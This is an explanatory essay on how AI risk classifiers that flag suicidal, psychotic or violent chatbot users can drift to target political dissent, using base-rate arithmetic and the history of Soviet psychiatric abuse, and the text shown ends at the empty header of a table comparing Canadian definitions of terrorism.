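# Keeping AI Risk Classifiers from Targeting Political Dissent

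## How AI systems flag risky users and how a category can drift

A risk classifier is a computer system that scores how likely a text, conversation or person is to involve a defined harm. Chatbot companies run them on users' conversations to find people who may be suicidal, psychotic or planning violence. Social media platforms use them to find extremist posts, and some police forces use related tools to identify people they consider dangerous. In each case the operator is looking for a harmful state in a person, such as a suicidal crisis or an intent to commit violence.

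Dissent is lawful expression or action against a government, a company or prevailing norms, however angry or unpopular. A furious citizen and a dangerous one can write nearly the same sentence. Even without software, people have applied categories meant for illness or danger to dissenters. Most famously, Soviet psychiatrists diagnosed political opponents as mentally ill.

### From a message to an action

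Suppose a user types this to a chatbot: "I can't live like this any more. Someone should burn that ministry to the ground." The writer might be suicidal, planning arson, or just angry that the ministry stopped his housing benefit that morning.

Before an AI system can flag a user's message, people at the company that runs it write a category, which is a written definition of what counts as, say, a threat of violence or a sign of suicidal intent. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), an OpenAI release note, describes the two main ways to turn that definition into something a computer can apply.

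In the older method, staff collect thousands of examples, label each one safe or unsafe under the policy, and train a model on the labeled examples, not on the policy itself. The model learns whatever distinguishes the unsafe examples from the safe ones, and the engineers hope that this matches what the policy's writers meant. If most of the threats in the examples happen to mention government buildings, the word "ministry" will raise the score.

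The newer method gives a language model the written policy along with each message. The model returns a verdict and a written chain of reasoning that the developer can inspect. An operator can change the category by editing a paragraph of the policy, without retraining the model, and can use the same model for purposes unrelated to safety. One of OpenAI's examples is a gaming forum that wants to find posts about cheating. But the method is slow and costly to run, and OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate. For self-harm, the company therefore uses small, fast models to pick out relevant content and a slower model that reads the policy to judge it.

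A trained classifier typically produces a score, say 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, that reflects how closely the message resembles the examples that people labelled harmful. The classifier uses the man's wording as a proxy, a measurable sign that stands in for the harm itself, and does not measure his intentions. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) explain that no one can directly observe quantities such as a convict's risk of reoffending, so people infer them from things they can observe. They argue that many of the harms critics find in such systems come from a mismatch between the quantity and the observations used to infer it. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) gives the example of an employer who wants to know the quality of employees and uses their past salary instead.

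The next step is setting a threshold, the score above which the system flags a case or someone acts on it. The ministry message is flagged at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7. An operator may also tie penalties to repetition. Under OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for software developers, repeated high-risk requests lead to a warning and, if they continue, a loss of access. Companies choose their thresholds and revise them. In a February 2026 letter to a Canadian minister, OpenAI promised to periodically reassess the thresholds it uses for potential violence.

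A flagged message may then go to a human reviewer, who can read the rest of the conversation. If the man pasted in the letter about his housing benefit ten messages earlier, that may settle the matter. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says this step exists because automated systems can pick up signals "without fully capturing intent or nuance". But reviewers apply the same written category as the software, and they mostly see cases that the software has flagged or another user has reported. Trained people also disagree. When OpenAI had clinicians rate a chatbot's replies in conversations about mental health, they agreed 71–77% of the time. They were judging the replies, not the users, but judging a stranger's state of mind from a transcript is probably no easier.

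The last step is an action. The mildest is to show crisis resources. Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, shows a banner of helplines when its classifier flags possible suicidal thoughts or fiction about suicide. The chatbot can also refuse a request. A company can end the chat or pause the account, and Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced both measures for users who fixate on violence. A company can also suspend the user altogether or make a referral, which means reporting the user to the police or another authority on its own initiative. A mistaken flag would only briefly irritate the man if it led to a banner, but it could also bring police to his door.

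### Counting the mistakes

Imagine 1,000 messages, of which 20 come from people who really are in the harmful state. The figures are invented.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The classifier catches 16 of the 20 harmful messages, so its recall, the share of harmful messages it catches, is 80%. It also flags 49 of the 980 harmless messages, a false-positive rate of 5%. Its precision, the share of flagged messages that are harmful, is 16 out of 65, or about 25%. The classifier therefore treats 95% of harmless messages correctly, but about three out of four of its flags are wrong, because harmless messages are so common that even 5% of them outnumber the harmful ones.

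Real harmful states are far rarer than 20 in 1,000. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and that 0.01% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. These estimates are rough, and OpenAI warns that with events this rare, small changes in measurement can change the numbers a lot. If the table used the suicide figure and kept the same error rates, a million messages would include 500 harmful ones. The classifier would catch 400 of them and wrongly flag about 50,000 other messages, so its precision would fall to 0.8%. For psychosis or mania, it would fall to roughly 0.16%. For half of its suicide flags to be correct, the classifier would need a false-positive rate of about 0.04%, roughly 1/125 of the rate in the table. OpenAI openly accepts the trade-off and compares it to screening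 for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

Human review can correct many of these errors. If reviewers rejected 45 of the 49 false positives in the table and kept all 16 harmful messages, precision would rise from 25% to 80%. At realistic rates, though, they would have to read about 50,000 harmless messages to confirm 400 harmful ones. Raising the threshold would reduce that reading, but the system would miss more people in danger.

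An average can also hide which messages are wrongly flagged most often. Suppose 50 of the 980 harmless messages are angry political ones, and the classifier flags 25 of them and 24 of the other 930. The overall false-positive rate is still 5%, but it is 50% for angry political messages and under 3% for everything else. A company that publishes only the overall figure could be truthful about its accuracy while its system flags half of the harmless angry political messages.

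The threshold for acting on a flag should depend on the action. Let *p* be the probability that a case is truly harmful, *a* the harm of acting on a harmless case, and *b* the harm of leaving a harmful one alone. By standard decision theory, an action that works is worthwhile when *p* × *b* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *a*, or equivalently when *p* > *a* / (*a* + *b*). A helpline banner barely affects a harmless reader, so even a tiny *p* justifies it. A needless police visit does more harm. Someone who thinks a missed attack is 99 times as bad as a needless visit should want *p* above 1%, and someone who thinks it is 9 times as bad should want *p* above 10%. Better engineering will not resolve that disagreement, because it is about how bad the two errors are.

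### Where dissent ends and harm begins

The working distinction between dissent and harm depends on what a person may be about to do, and to whom, not on what the person opposes. For example, a call to abolish the police is dissent, but a plan to shoot a police officer is a harm even if the person has a political motive.

Cases in the middle are hard to judge. An operator cannot exempt political speech, because some political movements do plan violence and anyone else could evade detection by adding a slogan. People also rarely announce a crime in full. OpenAI keeps its referral criteria flexible because a user may never mention the target, means and timing of an attack. This is sensible for catching attackers who are vague about their plans, but it also leaves more room to misjudge protesters who speak vaguely.

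People in crisis often speak politically. A man with psychosis who believes the state is following him may describe it in similar words to a journalist whom the state really is following. Crisis and political expression can also overlap. A person who intends to set himself on fire in protest is making a political statement and is also in mortal danger.

Limiting dissent to "lawful" acts is a problem because a government can turn marchers into offenders by banning their march. Sitting down in a road may also be illegal and harm nobody. The strict definition excludes it from dissent, but being illegal does not make it a sign of violent intent or illness, so a classifier built to find those should not flag it.

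Both errors do harm. An attacker whom the system misses may kill people. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had flagged and banned the account of the suspect in the Tumbler Ridge shooting about eight months beforehand without telling the police, who alleged that she killed eight people. In that case the software did flag the account, and people now question the later decision not to tell the police. A protester who is flagged by mistake may lose an account, face questioning by armed officers or acquire a police record, and others who hear about it may decide to keep quiet.

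A missed attack is much more visible than a wrongful flag, because it leads the news and reporters look for the warning signs, while someone wrongly flagged may never find out. Even published totals reveal little. OpenAI disclosed more than 200 law enforcement referrals for the third quarter of 2026, but it did not say how many led to arrests or charges, or how the figure compared with earlier quarters (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). Public pressure will therefore tend to push a company's thresholds down.

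### Three kinds of drift

A low threshold produces more false positives of every kind. Drift is a more specific problem, in which a category meant for a harmful state comes to cover dissent. This can happen in three ways.

**Drift in definition** occurs when the written category expands. For example, a platform bans "threats of violence against officials", and two revisions later the rule covers "hostility towards public institutions".

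**Drift in measurement** means that the definition stays the same, but the labels or signals used to apply it pick out dissent. For example, the rule still covers only threats, but the contractors who label the training examples mark insults to the police as threats, so the trained model gives them high scores. Despite the name, this problem can exist from the first day.

**Drift in use** occurs when an operator uses a system built to detect one thing for a different purpose. For example, an employer might install a tool to find staff at risk of suicide, then give managers the tool's list of distressed employees during a strike.

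Each of these kinds of drift shows up in different evidence. An outsider can find drift in definition by comparing old and new versions of a policy, if the operator publishes them. Drift in measurement does not change the policy, so finding it requires testing what the classifier flags. In the strike example, the policy and the scores could both be sound, and only a record of who received the list would show what the employer had done. A classifier trained on labelled examples is especially prone to drift in measurement, because it depends on the labellers' decisions. Models that read the policy directly reduce that dependence, but they let an operator change the definition or purpose just by editing a document.

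Machine-learning researchers use the word "drift" in a different sense. If *X* is the input (the text of a message) and *Y* is the correct label (harmful or harmless), their joint probability is P(*X*, *Y*) = P(*Y*|*X*) × P(*X*). *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) classifies shifts by which probability changes. Covariate shift is a change in P(*X*) alone, as when users take up new slang. Label shift is a change in P(*Y*), as when more people are in crisis after an earthquake. Concept drift in the strict sense is a change in P(*Y*|*X*), so that the same words now mean something different, as when a harmless phrase becomes a code for an attack. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a review of the field, uses "concept drift" more loosely, for any change in the joint probability over time.

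Concept drift usually happens because the world changes after a model is trained. The model makes more errors on new examples, and engineers notice and retrain it. A category can drift towards dissent even when people write the same angry messages with the same intentions as before, because the institution has changed what it labels or what it does with the result. A rewritten definition formally changes P(*Y*|*X*), since the same message now gets a different label, so a statistical drift detector might well register it. But the standard remedy, retraining on the new labels, would then do harm by fitting the model to the wider definition. Its measured accuracy would recover while it flagged more protesters.

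## How psychiatric diagnoses were extended to dissidents

Soviet psychiatry is the best-documented case of drift towards dissent. Much like a risk classifier, a psychiatrist making a diagnosis compares a person's speech and behaviour with a written category. From about 1960 until the late 1980s, Soviet psychiatrists used such comparisons to diagnose many critics of the government as mentally ill. *Psychiatry as a Tool of Repression Against Dissidents in the USSR* (van Voren, 2011) concludes that hospitals confined thousands of dissenters for political reasons. Robert van Voren has campaigned against the practice for decades and is not a neutral witness, but some of his best evidence comes from the files of the Communist Party and the KGB, the Soviet secret police.

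### A diagnosis that fitted dissenters

People with schizophrenia typically become psychotic, meaning they lose touch with reality, for example by hearing voices or holding fixed false beliefs. Andrei Snezhnevsky, who dominated Soviet psychiatry for almost forty years, taught that the illness was much more common than other psychiatrists thought, because it could start with mild symptoms and progress slowly. He called the mildest form sluggish schizophrenia. *Psychiatry in post-communist Ukraine* (Ougrin, Gluzman and Dratcu, 2006) explains that a patient could have it without any psychotic symptoms. Conflict with authorities, poor social adaptation and pessimism were enough for a diagnosis of one variant, called "sluggish schizophrenia with scanty symptoms".

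Snezhnevsky also taught that an untrained observer might notice nothing wrong. This made the diagnosis very hard to refute, because even if a man's wife and colleagues insisted that he was sane, their testimony was consistent with the theory.

According to this theory, some patients overrated their own importance and had grandiose ideas about reforming society. Van Voren lists "reform delusions", "struggle for the truth" and "perseverance" among the symptoms. Almost any committed dissident shows all three, because he wants to change the system, believes he is right, and carries on after officials tell him to stop. In 1987 two Soviet psychiatrists defended the diagnosis in the newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda*. Marat Vartanyan said that such a patient could seem healthy, and even cleverer than the person talking to him, until someone mentioned his favourite subject. Andrei Mukhin said that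 hospitals held these people because "they disseminate their pathological reformist ideas among the masses".

The idea behind the diagnosis is older than Snezhnevsky's work, although Psychiatric News' *Soviets Gets APA, WPA Scrutiny Over Abuse of Psychiatry* (2016) describes the diagnosis as his convenient invention. According to *“Early Psychosis” as a mirror of biologist controversies*, psychiatrists in Moscow were studying "mild" or "masked" schizophrenia as early as 1924. The director of their institute linked the concept to a political reorganisation of medicine, which had closed private practices and concentrated patients in public clinics. These clinics probably saw many people with mild complaints, so doctors had an ordinary reason to want a category for them. According to *Politicization of psychiatry and the improvement of ethical standards in the 1970s*, Western psychiatrists restricted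 schizophrenia to its most severe forms during the 1960s and 1970s, while Snezhnevsky's school kept its broad definition. This partly explains why the gap between Moscow and the West later grew.

Outsiders could see from Soviet journals how broad that definition was. The Canadian psychiatrist Harold Merskey and his colleague Bronislava Shafran analysed 64 articles on schizophrenia from 1978 and 1983, all from a journal that Snezhnevsky edited. They concluded that the slowly progressing form could include many conditions that doctors elsewhere would probably call depression, anxiety or a personality disorder. Semyon Gluzman, a Ukrainian psychiatrist and former dissident, later read a larger set of Soviet studies, some of which barely hid their political content. One recommended compulsory treatment in an ordinary hospital for patients who had "delusional ideas of reform" but were not very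 active, and a special hospital with prison-like security for patients with "extreme social dangerousness". The choice of hospital seems to have depended on how much patients acted on their ideas.

### From an arrest to a special hospital

In most well-known cases, the police took an interest in a person before any doctor did. Suppose a man has handed out leaflets criticising the Communist Party. The KGB arrests him for "anti-Soviet agitation and propaganda" under Article 70 of the Russian criminal code, or for slandering the Soviet state under Article 190-1. If the investigators consider his mental state abnormal, they ask forensic psychiatrists to examine him. If the psychiatrists disagree, or the case is politically sensitive, the investigators can send him to the Serbsky Institute of Forensic Psychiatry in Moscow, where psychiatrists find him unfit to stand trial. A court then holds a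 perfunctory hearing in his absence and commits him to a special psychiatric hospital, run by the Ministry of Internal Affairs.

Human Rights Watch's *The Legacy of Psychiatric Abuse in the USSR* (1990) explains why confining dissidents in psychiatric hospitals suited the authorities. They did not have to build a court case, and they could control dissidents with drugs and hold them with no end date. Tobin's *Political abuse of psychiatry in authoritarian systems* (2013) adds that people see discharge from a hospital as a medical decision, so there is little discussion of how long someone should stay.

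To commit the man, the court had to find that he was socially dangerous as well as ill. Soviet courts apparently counted any crime as socially dangerous, and they almost automatically treated offenses under the political articles of the criminal code as a "special danger to society". Once he had a diagnosis, the leaflets were therefore enough to commit him, and nobody had to show that he was likely to hurt anyone.

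The dissident psychiatrist Anatoly Koryagin examined 17 people whom the authorities had hospitalised or might hospitalise, and found that the length of a stay seemed to match the prison sentence for the same offence. People accused of slandering the state usually stayed about three years, the maximum sentence for that crime, and those accused of anti-Soviet agitation usually stayed seven years or more. The sample is small, but the pattern is difficult to explain medically, because the length of a medical confinement should depend on the patient's condition.

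Ougrin and colleagues write that a dissident's only realistic way out was to renounce his views in public, after which his doctors could declare him cured. Even then, he stayed on a psychiatric register and could lose a job because of it. If he "relapsed", KGB officers could persuade a local clinic to readmit him.

Nobody knows the full number of victims. F. V. Kondratiev, an associate of the Serbsky Institute, counted the people who came to its political department between 1961 and 1996, and found 309 charged with anti-Soviet agitation and 61 with slandering the state. He conceded that the true figure might be higher, because political suspects also faced other charges, such as hooliganism. In 1976 the Stasi, the East German secret police, recorded Soviet figures for 1974, according to which 89 people were arrested for the two political crimes and half of them were mentally ill. That proportion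 is hard to believe for people arrested because of their opinions.

Human Rights Watch reports that bosses and spouses also used the system to commit troublesome people who had nothing to do with dissent. *Cold War in Psychiatry* (2011), a review of van Voren's book of that name, mentions others who had merely pestered local officials with complaints. In 1971 the director of a hospital in Tomsk told his staff to expect a large number of patients on 4–7 November, around the anniversary of the revolution. All would have "paranoid schizophrenia" on their papers, and the staff were to admit every one. By then the diagnosis was being used to clear the streets, which plainly shows how far its use had drifted.

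The authorities also wanted to expand the system. In 1969 a KGB general in the Krasnodar region reported that the region had 3,785 psychiatric beds but needed to hospitalise 11,000 to 12,000 people. Many of them may have been ordinary patients, but those he listed as dangerous included people who wanted to found political parties and one who had proposed a council to supervise the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee. Yuri Andropov, the KGB's chairman, forwarded the report to the Politburo and noted that other parts of the country had similar problems.

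### Why no other psychiatrist could object

After General Pyotr Grigorenko, a well-known dissident, was arrested in Tashkent, a professor there examined him and declared him sane. The authorities hastily flew him to Moscow, where the Serbsky Institute declared him mentally ill, and he spent 1970 to 1973 in a special psychiatric hospital.

Soviet psychiatric institutions had an informal ranking, with research institutes at the top and local outpatient clinics at the bottom. Lower institutions had to follow a diagnosis from a higher one, and a clinic doctor who changed it appeared to be attacking his superiors. He also had nowhere else to work, since the state employed every psychiatrist.

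The accused had no right of appeal. His relatives could appeal for him, but they could not get an independent second opinion by nominating their own psychiatrist, because the law regarded all psychiatrists as fully independent and equally credible.

Many doctors may not have known enough to object. In Psychiatric News' *‘Hyperdiagnosis’ Found Pervasive*, William Carpenter, an American psychiatrist, recalls Gluzman telling him that psychiatrists outside Moscow had relatively poor training and could hardly question a diagnosis from the capital. Foreign journals might have shown these doctors that psychiatrists elsewhere diagnosed mental illness differently, but such journals were rare, and the main library in Moscow kept many of them in a closed collection.

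Koryagin did object. He examined prominent dissidents and found them healthy. He published his findings in the British journal *The Lancet* and spent six years in prison.

Agreement among Soviet psychiatrists was thus almost no evidence that they were right. People may all agree on a set of labels only because none of them could safely dissent from the first one. The clinicians who rated chatbot replies for OpenAI were at least free to disagree.

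### Two checks from outside

The first good test of Moscow's diagnoses came from a World Health Organization study unrelated to dissidents. The organization set up the International Pilot Study of Schizophrenia to find out whether psychiatrists in different countries meant the same thing by schizophrenia. *The International Pilot Study of Schizophrenia* (Leff, Sartorius and colleagues, 1992) describes its design. Between April 1968 and September 1969, researchers examined 1,202 patients at nine centres, including Moscow, Washington, London and Ibadan in Nigeria. They used one standard interview, in eight languages, to record each patient's symptoms, and psychiatrists at each centre made their own diagnoses. A computer program called CATEGO then classified the recorded symptoms by a single set of rules, so that the researchers could compare every centre against the same standard.

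Patients diagnosed with schizophrenia at seven centres were clinically very similar, but psychiatrists in Moscow and Washington applied the diagnosis more broadly. Van Voren adds that the program reclassified Moscow's cases as non-psychotic far more often than cases from any other country.

Interviewers within a centre agreed closely about the symptoms, at 0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and agreement between centres was only about 5% lower. The Moscow psychiatrists therefore probably differed from the others in how they defined the illness, not in which symptoms they saw.

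Psychiatrists in Washington also defined schizophrenia broadly, but the United States did not systematically confine its dissidents in hospitals. A broad definition makes abuse easier, though it does not show that abuse has happened. When researchers re-examined schizophrenic patients in Moscow five years later, nearly 60% had psychotic symptoms, about the same share as in Aarhus, Denmark, where psychiatrists used a narrower definition. So Moscow's patients were not, in general, healthy people who had been falsely diagnosed. A diagnosis can be correct for most of the people who receive it and still be loose enough to include a dissident who hands out leaflets.

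The political cases themselves were checked only twenty years later. In early 1989 the Soviet government admitted an official American delegation of 26 psychiatrists, forensic experts and specialists on the Soviet Union. *Soviet Psychiatry and Human Rights* reports that the delegation chose which patients to see, from cases in which people suspected a political motive, and which four hospitals to inspect, two of them special hospitals. The delegation named the hospitals only a week before it arrived, which left the hosts little time to prepare. The Americans interviewed 27 current or former patients, recorded the interviews on video and released a 100-page report in July.

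Carpenter belonged to a team of four that interviewed recently released patients. He recalls that the team found no schizophrenia or other psychotic illness in any of them, though some had milder symptoms. The patient he remembers best was a robust, assertive man in his fifties with a long history of political trouble. Carpenter thought the man might be slightly manic or grandiose, and that he might have made a charismatic political leader.

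The delegation found that doctors had stretched schizophrenia and other diagnoses to cover normal behaviour, a problem it called "hyperdiagnosis". Doctors had recorded "unitary activity", a strong commitment to one cause such as political reform, as a sign of psychopathy. One patient's "failure to adapt to society" was that he could not live without getting arrested, so the arrests that had brought him to the psychiatrists became part of the evidence that he was ill.

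Of the patients the delegation asked about their court cases, almost none had ever met a defence lawyer, all but one had been tried in their absence, and none reported seeing the experts' findings. A new law required a review of each patient twice a year, but these usually took less than ten minutes and involved no independent decision.

The delegation had picked cases because they were suspicious, so its findings cannot show how many Soviet patients were political prisoners. A man who was well in 1989 might also have been ill when he was first committed. Even so, Soviet officials had spent nearly two decades defending these cases. The Soviet Foreign Ministry largely accepted the findings, while denying that the abuse was deliberate and systemic. Soviet psychiatrists disputed some conclusions but called the report "a valuable and useful document".

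### How the World Psychiatric Association responded

Psychiatrists abroad had known of the abuse since about 1970. In 1971 the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky smuggled out documents on the confinement of six people, and Soviet courts sent him to prison for it. Critics raised the issue that year at the congress of the World Psychiatric Association (WPA), the international federation of psychiatric societies. The association set up an ethics committee in 1973.

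The Soviet authorities treated the criticism as a propaganda problem. Bukovsky Archive's *Abuse of psychiatry, Western response* (2017) reproduces a September 1976 letter in which Andropov proposed that the Health Ministry respond through international scientific exchanges before the next congress, supported by organised propaganda. The plan failed, and at the 1977 congress in Hawaii the WPA declared that psychiatrists must not take part in compulsory treatment of people who are not ill. It also passed a resolution that condemned political abuse and named the Soviet Union. Two years later it created a committee to review complaints.

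In 1983 the Soviet psychiatric society left the World Psychiatric Association (WPA), five months before a congress that might have expelled it. Some Western psychiatrists regretted the departure. Walter Reich, an American psychiatrist, had opposed expulsion because meetings were a place to confront Soviet colleagues. He thought those colleagues would now have no reason to attend, hear criticism or receive visitors. The WPA readmitted the society in 1989 on conditions that included an inspection. Human Rights Watch thought this was a mistake because it removed much of the incentive to reform.

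Van Voren believes that the loss of face caused by the campaign helped end the abuse. The timing gives him some support. For years before 1986, campaigners knew of 200 to 300 political prisoners in psychiatric detention. The authorities released about 70 activists in 1986 and 1987, and another 30 to 40 in 1988 and 1989, during and after the negotiations over the American visit. But Mikhail Gorbachev was relaxing political controls in the same years, and nobody can cleanly separate the two causes. The WPA could shame and exclude its Soviet members, but it had no power to free detainees. Eighteen years passed between Bukovsky's documents and the American interviews, which took place only because the Soviet government agreed to them. Ougrin and colleagues wrote that, as of 2006, no Soviet psychiatrist had been held accountable for the abuse.

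### Did the doctors believe their own diagnoses?

Van Voren thinks the leaders knew exactly what they were doing. He cites Yakov Landau of the Serbsky Institute, who said on Polish television in 2001 that the KGB had given the institute "very responsible work" and that "we knew what they expected". Koryagin's testimony supports this view. In Psychiatric Times' *Koryagin, Suspicious of Glasnost, Recounts Ongoing Soviet Abuses* (1988), he insists that the political prisoners did not meet even Snezhnevsky's own criteria for sluggish schizophrenia. If he was right, a bad definition cannot fully explain their diagnoses, because someone was also misapplying it.

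Snezhnevsky's own role is harder to judge. Two psychiatrists who had worked at his research centre described him as a talented scientist and "an amoral politician" who put the authorities' demands above the truth. They believed he had not designed the repression but had gone along with it because he wanted to keep doing research.

Van Voren (2016), in *Ending political abuse of psychiatry*, argues that most ordinary psychiatrists sincerely believed the dissidents were ill. They had no contact with colleagues abroad and could not otherwise explain why anyone would give up a career and a family for an idea. The diagnosis also spared them awkward questions about their own conformity. Ada Korotenko, a Ukrainian psychiatrist, helped examine sixty former victims in the 1990s and found that friends of hers had signed some of the original diagnoses. She realised that the patients had been in hospital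 for non-medical reasons, and that she could have written the same diagnoses herself.

Richard Bonnie, an American law professor, puts less weight on individual motives. He and his Soviet colleague Svetlana Polubinskaya described the repression of dissidents as only the most obvious symptom of an authoritarian system, in which an elastic idea of mental disorder covered every kind of unorthodox thinking. *Coercive Psychiatry and Human Rights* makes a similar point. In such a system, a doctor could do harm just by practising normally. Gluzman gives a more practical explanation, as Carpenter reports it, which is that doctors outside Moscow lacked the training to know better. Carpenter suspects that many of them did know they were treating dissidents.

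The evidence does not show how many doctors belonged to each group. Most of it is recollection, and doctors looking back have a strong motive to remember being sincere. But Korotenko had little to gain by saying that she might have written those diagnoses. Her account is the most useful one for people building classifiers, because it means that drift does not require bad intentions. The contractors in the earlier example, who label insults to the police as threats, may sincerely believe that they are preventing violence.

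Which remedies will work also depends on whether the psychiatrists are diagnosing honestly. A clearer definition helps those who are trying to apply it properly, which is why later diagnostic manuals added an exclusion clause, but it does little to stop those who have already decided on the diagnosis. Carpenter argues that the Soviets did not need sluggish schizophrenia and could have used any manual, including the American one, to label dissidents as ill. Preventing that requires someone outside the institution who can re-examine the case.

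### Other countries

American doctors classed resistance as illness long before Snezhnevsky. In 1851 Samuel Cartwright, a physician in the slaveholding South, described "drapetomania", a supposed disease that made enslaved people run away. His definition included dissent from the start, so the diagnosis did not have to be broadened to cover it.

In 1958 Mississippi police arrested Clennon King, a Black activist trying to enrol at the state's all-white university, on the ground that any Black person who tried this must be crazy. He spent twelve days in a mental hospital, as Levine recounts in *10 of the Worst Political Abuses of U.S. Psychiatry and Psychology*. The local police acted without any national programme or special diagnosis.

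After the Detroit riots of 1967, three Boston doctors, Vernon Mark, William Sweet and Frank Ervin, published a letter in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. They pointed out that most people in poor neighbourhoods had not rioted, and asked whether brain disease might help explain the violence of those who had. Arson and sniping are real harms, and it is reasonable to ask why one person commits them and his neighbour does not. But looking for the answer in the rioter's brain draws attention away from what he was angry about. A screening programme based on the doctors' question would also have looked for patients in the neighbourhoods that were protesting.

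*The Protest Psychosis* (2010), by the psychiatrist Jonathan Metzl, describes a subtler change he found in the records of Ionia State Hospital in Michigan. During the 1960s and 1970s, the patients diagnosed with schizophrenia there were increasingly Black men, many of them from Detroit. In 1968 the American diagnostic manual began to describe patients with paranoid schizophrenia as frequently hostile and aggressive. Levine summarises the book as showing that doctors diagnosed African Americans with schizophrenia because of their civil rights ideas. That claim is stronger than hospital records can prove, since courts and police also influenced who arrived at Ionia. The case is still worrying because it shows how diagnoses could shift without anyone ordering it. This will happen if a manual lists hostility as a sign of illness and doctors more readily see hostility in angry Black men.

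The dispute over China is also about motive. Robin Munro, a human rights researcher, charged in *Judicial Psychiatry in China* that the authorities were systematically using psychiatry against political opponents. His later book *Dangerous Minds*, published by Human Rights Watch in 2002, describes the confinement of political protesters and of followers of Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement. ChinaFile's review of the book, *China’s Psychiatric Terror*, refers to hundreds of political dissidents in the police-run Ankang hospitals. Their diagnoses included "delusions of reform", which is close to the Soviet wording.

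Sing Lee and Arthur Kleinman, two psychiatrists with long experience of Chinese mental health care, replied that Munro had inferred too much from official texts and that poor training could explain many wrong diagnoses. This is a fair objection to the claim of central direction, but a patient would be harmed even if his doctor had honestly mistaken his politics for a delusion. Poor training also doesn't explain every report. Van Voren describes "petitioners" who travel to Beijing to complain about local officials and end up in hospital, where staff frighten them with psychiatric "treatment".

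In Russia the practice almost stopped when the Soviet Union collapsed, then slowly returned. Van Voren counted more cases after 2000, including that of Mikhail Kosenko, whom a court sent for compulsory treatment after a protest in Moscow. In 2016 he saw no systematic campaign and blamed most cases on local disputes and bribery. Since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russian courts have also ordered psychiatric treatment for opponents of the war. In 2023 a court ordered it for Viktoria Petrova of St Petersburg, whom prosecutors had charged over anti-war posts online. Russian psychiatrists also remained isolated from their foreign colleagues long after 1991. Van Voren estimated that 80–90% of ordinary Russian psychiatrists knew no foreign language, which let their leaders pretend that the rest of the world accepted sluggish schizophrenia.

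### Does the comparison apply to private companies?

These cases differ in scale and cruelty, but three conditions recur. The diagnostic category was loose enough for opposition to count as evidence of illness. The people applying it worked for, or depended on, an institution that the dissent troubled. The person diagnosed had no practical way to get an independent examination, and his protests could count as a further symptom. Moscow had a central plan, but Mississippi's police acted without one, and Metzl's account does not require one.

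A sceptic can fairly reply that a chatbot company in a democracy is nothing like the Serbsky Institute. It cannot lock people up or inject them with drugs. Its users can move to a competitor, journalists can expose it and courts can overrule it. It has no official ideology to defend, and usually little reason to care whether a user hates the government. Van Voren concludes that systematic political use of psychiatry occurs only in totalitarian countries, where the authorities permit a single view of the world. If he is right, the Soviet case is the least relevant to chatbot companies, despite being the most notorious.

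The sceptic is probably right about systematic confinement, and nothing in the Soviet record suggests that chatbot companies will start to practise it. But isolated cases of psychiatric abuse do happen in democracies. Van Voren describes one in the Netherlands, where the Ministry of Defence tried to silence a social worker by falsifying his psychiatric diagnoses. He also mentions whistle-blowers who were treated similarly for reporting illegal practices by large corporations. People have also been wrong before to be confident that the problem exists only elsewhere. Heath-Kelly (2021) notes that during the Cold War, psychiatric associations on both sides described psychiatry at home as impartial and psychiatry abroad as political.

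A company can reproduce the conditions for error even without the power to imprison. It may write the category, train the classifier on it, instruct the reviewers and decide the appeals, much as one school in Moscow wrote the theory, edited the journal and issued diagnoses that nobody below it could change. Even a company that doesn't dislike dissent can widen a definition for fear of missing an attacker, and angry political messages are among the most likely to fall within the wider definition. Courts and newspapers can correct only the decisions that somebody finds out about. According to *Rift Changed U.S. Psychiatry* in Psychiatric News, Bonnie concluded from the Soviet case that a psychiatrist's power to treat people against their will needs criteria set by society and independent outside review. A company that sets its own criteria and reviews its own decisions meets neither requirement.

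As the sceptic argues, competition limits the harm of an unfair account ban, because the user can open an account with a competitor the same day. But competition doesn't help him once the company has sent his name to the police. In most of the famous Soviet cases, the police picked the suspect and then asked for a diagnosis. When a company refers a user, its judgment comes first, and the police may know little about him except that the company considered him dangerous.

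## How definitions of extremism widen to cover lawful opposition

Whether a company considers a user dangerous depends first on how it defines the danger. Governments have written many of the definitions of extremism, and some now cover more than they used to.

The Australian psychologist Nick Haslam named this kind of widening in *Concept Creep* (2016). He traced six concepts, including bullying, trauma and prejudice, through decades of psychological research. He argued that each had expanded to cover milder cases, which he called vertical creep, and new kinds of case, which he called horizontal creep. Bullying once meant repeated aggression by a stronger child against a weaker one. Researchers later applied the word to less severe and less repetitive behaviour (vertical creep) and to adults in offices (horizontal creep). Haslam did not think that every expansion was a mistake, since office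 bullying is real and people had neglected it.

People can also widen a category without noticing. David Levari and colleagues, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment* (2018), showed volunteers dots ranging from purple to blue and asked which were blue. When the researchers made blue dots rarer, the volunteers began to call purple dots blue. Volunteers looking for threatening faces widened that category in the same way. A reviewer who looks for extremists all day and seldom finds one may begin to count more people as extremists, though judging dots is very different from judging political speech.

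### Two Canadian definitions of terrorism

Canada is a useful example because anyone can compare the old text with the new one. The Government of Canada's *Criminal Code* (1985) has defined "terrorist activity" since 2001, and prosecutors use that definition against people accused of terrorism. On 10 June 2026, the government introduced the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), the proposed Safe Social Media Act, which defines an "act of terrorism or violent extremism" for social media and chatbot companies.

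Part of the Code's definition lists crimes from international treaties, such as hijacking and hostage-taking. The table compares the rest with the bill.

| | Criminal Code, s. 83.01 | Bill C-34 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
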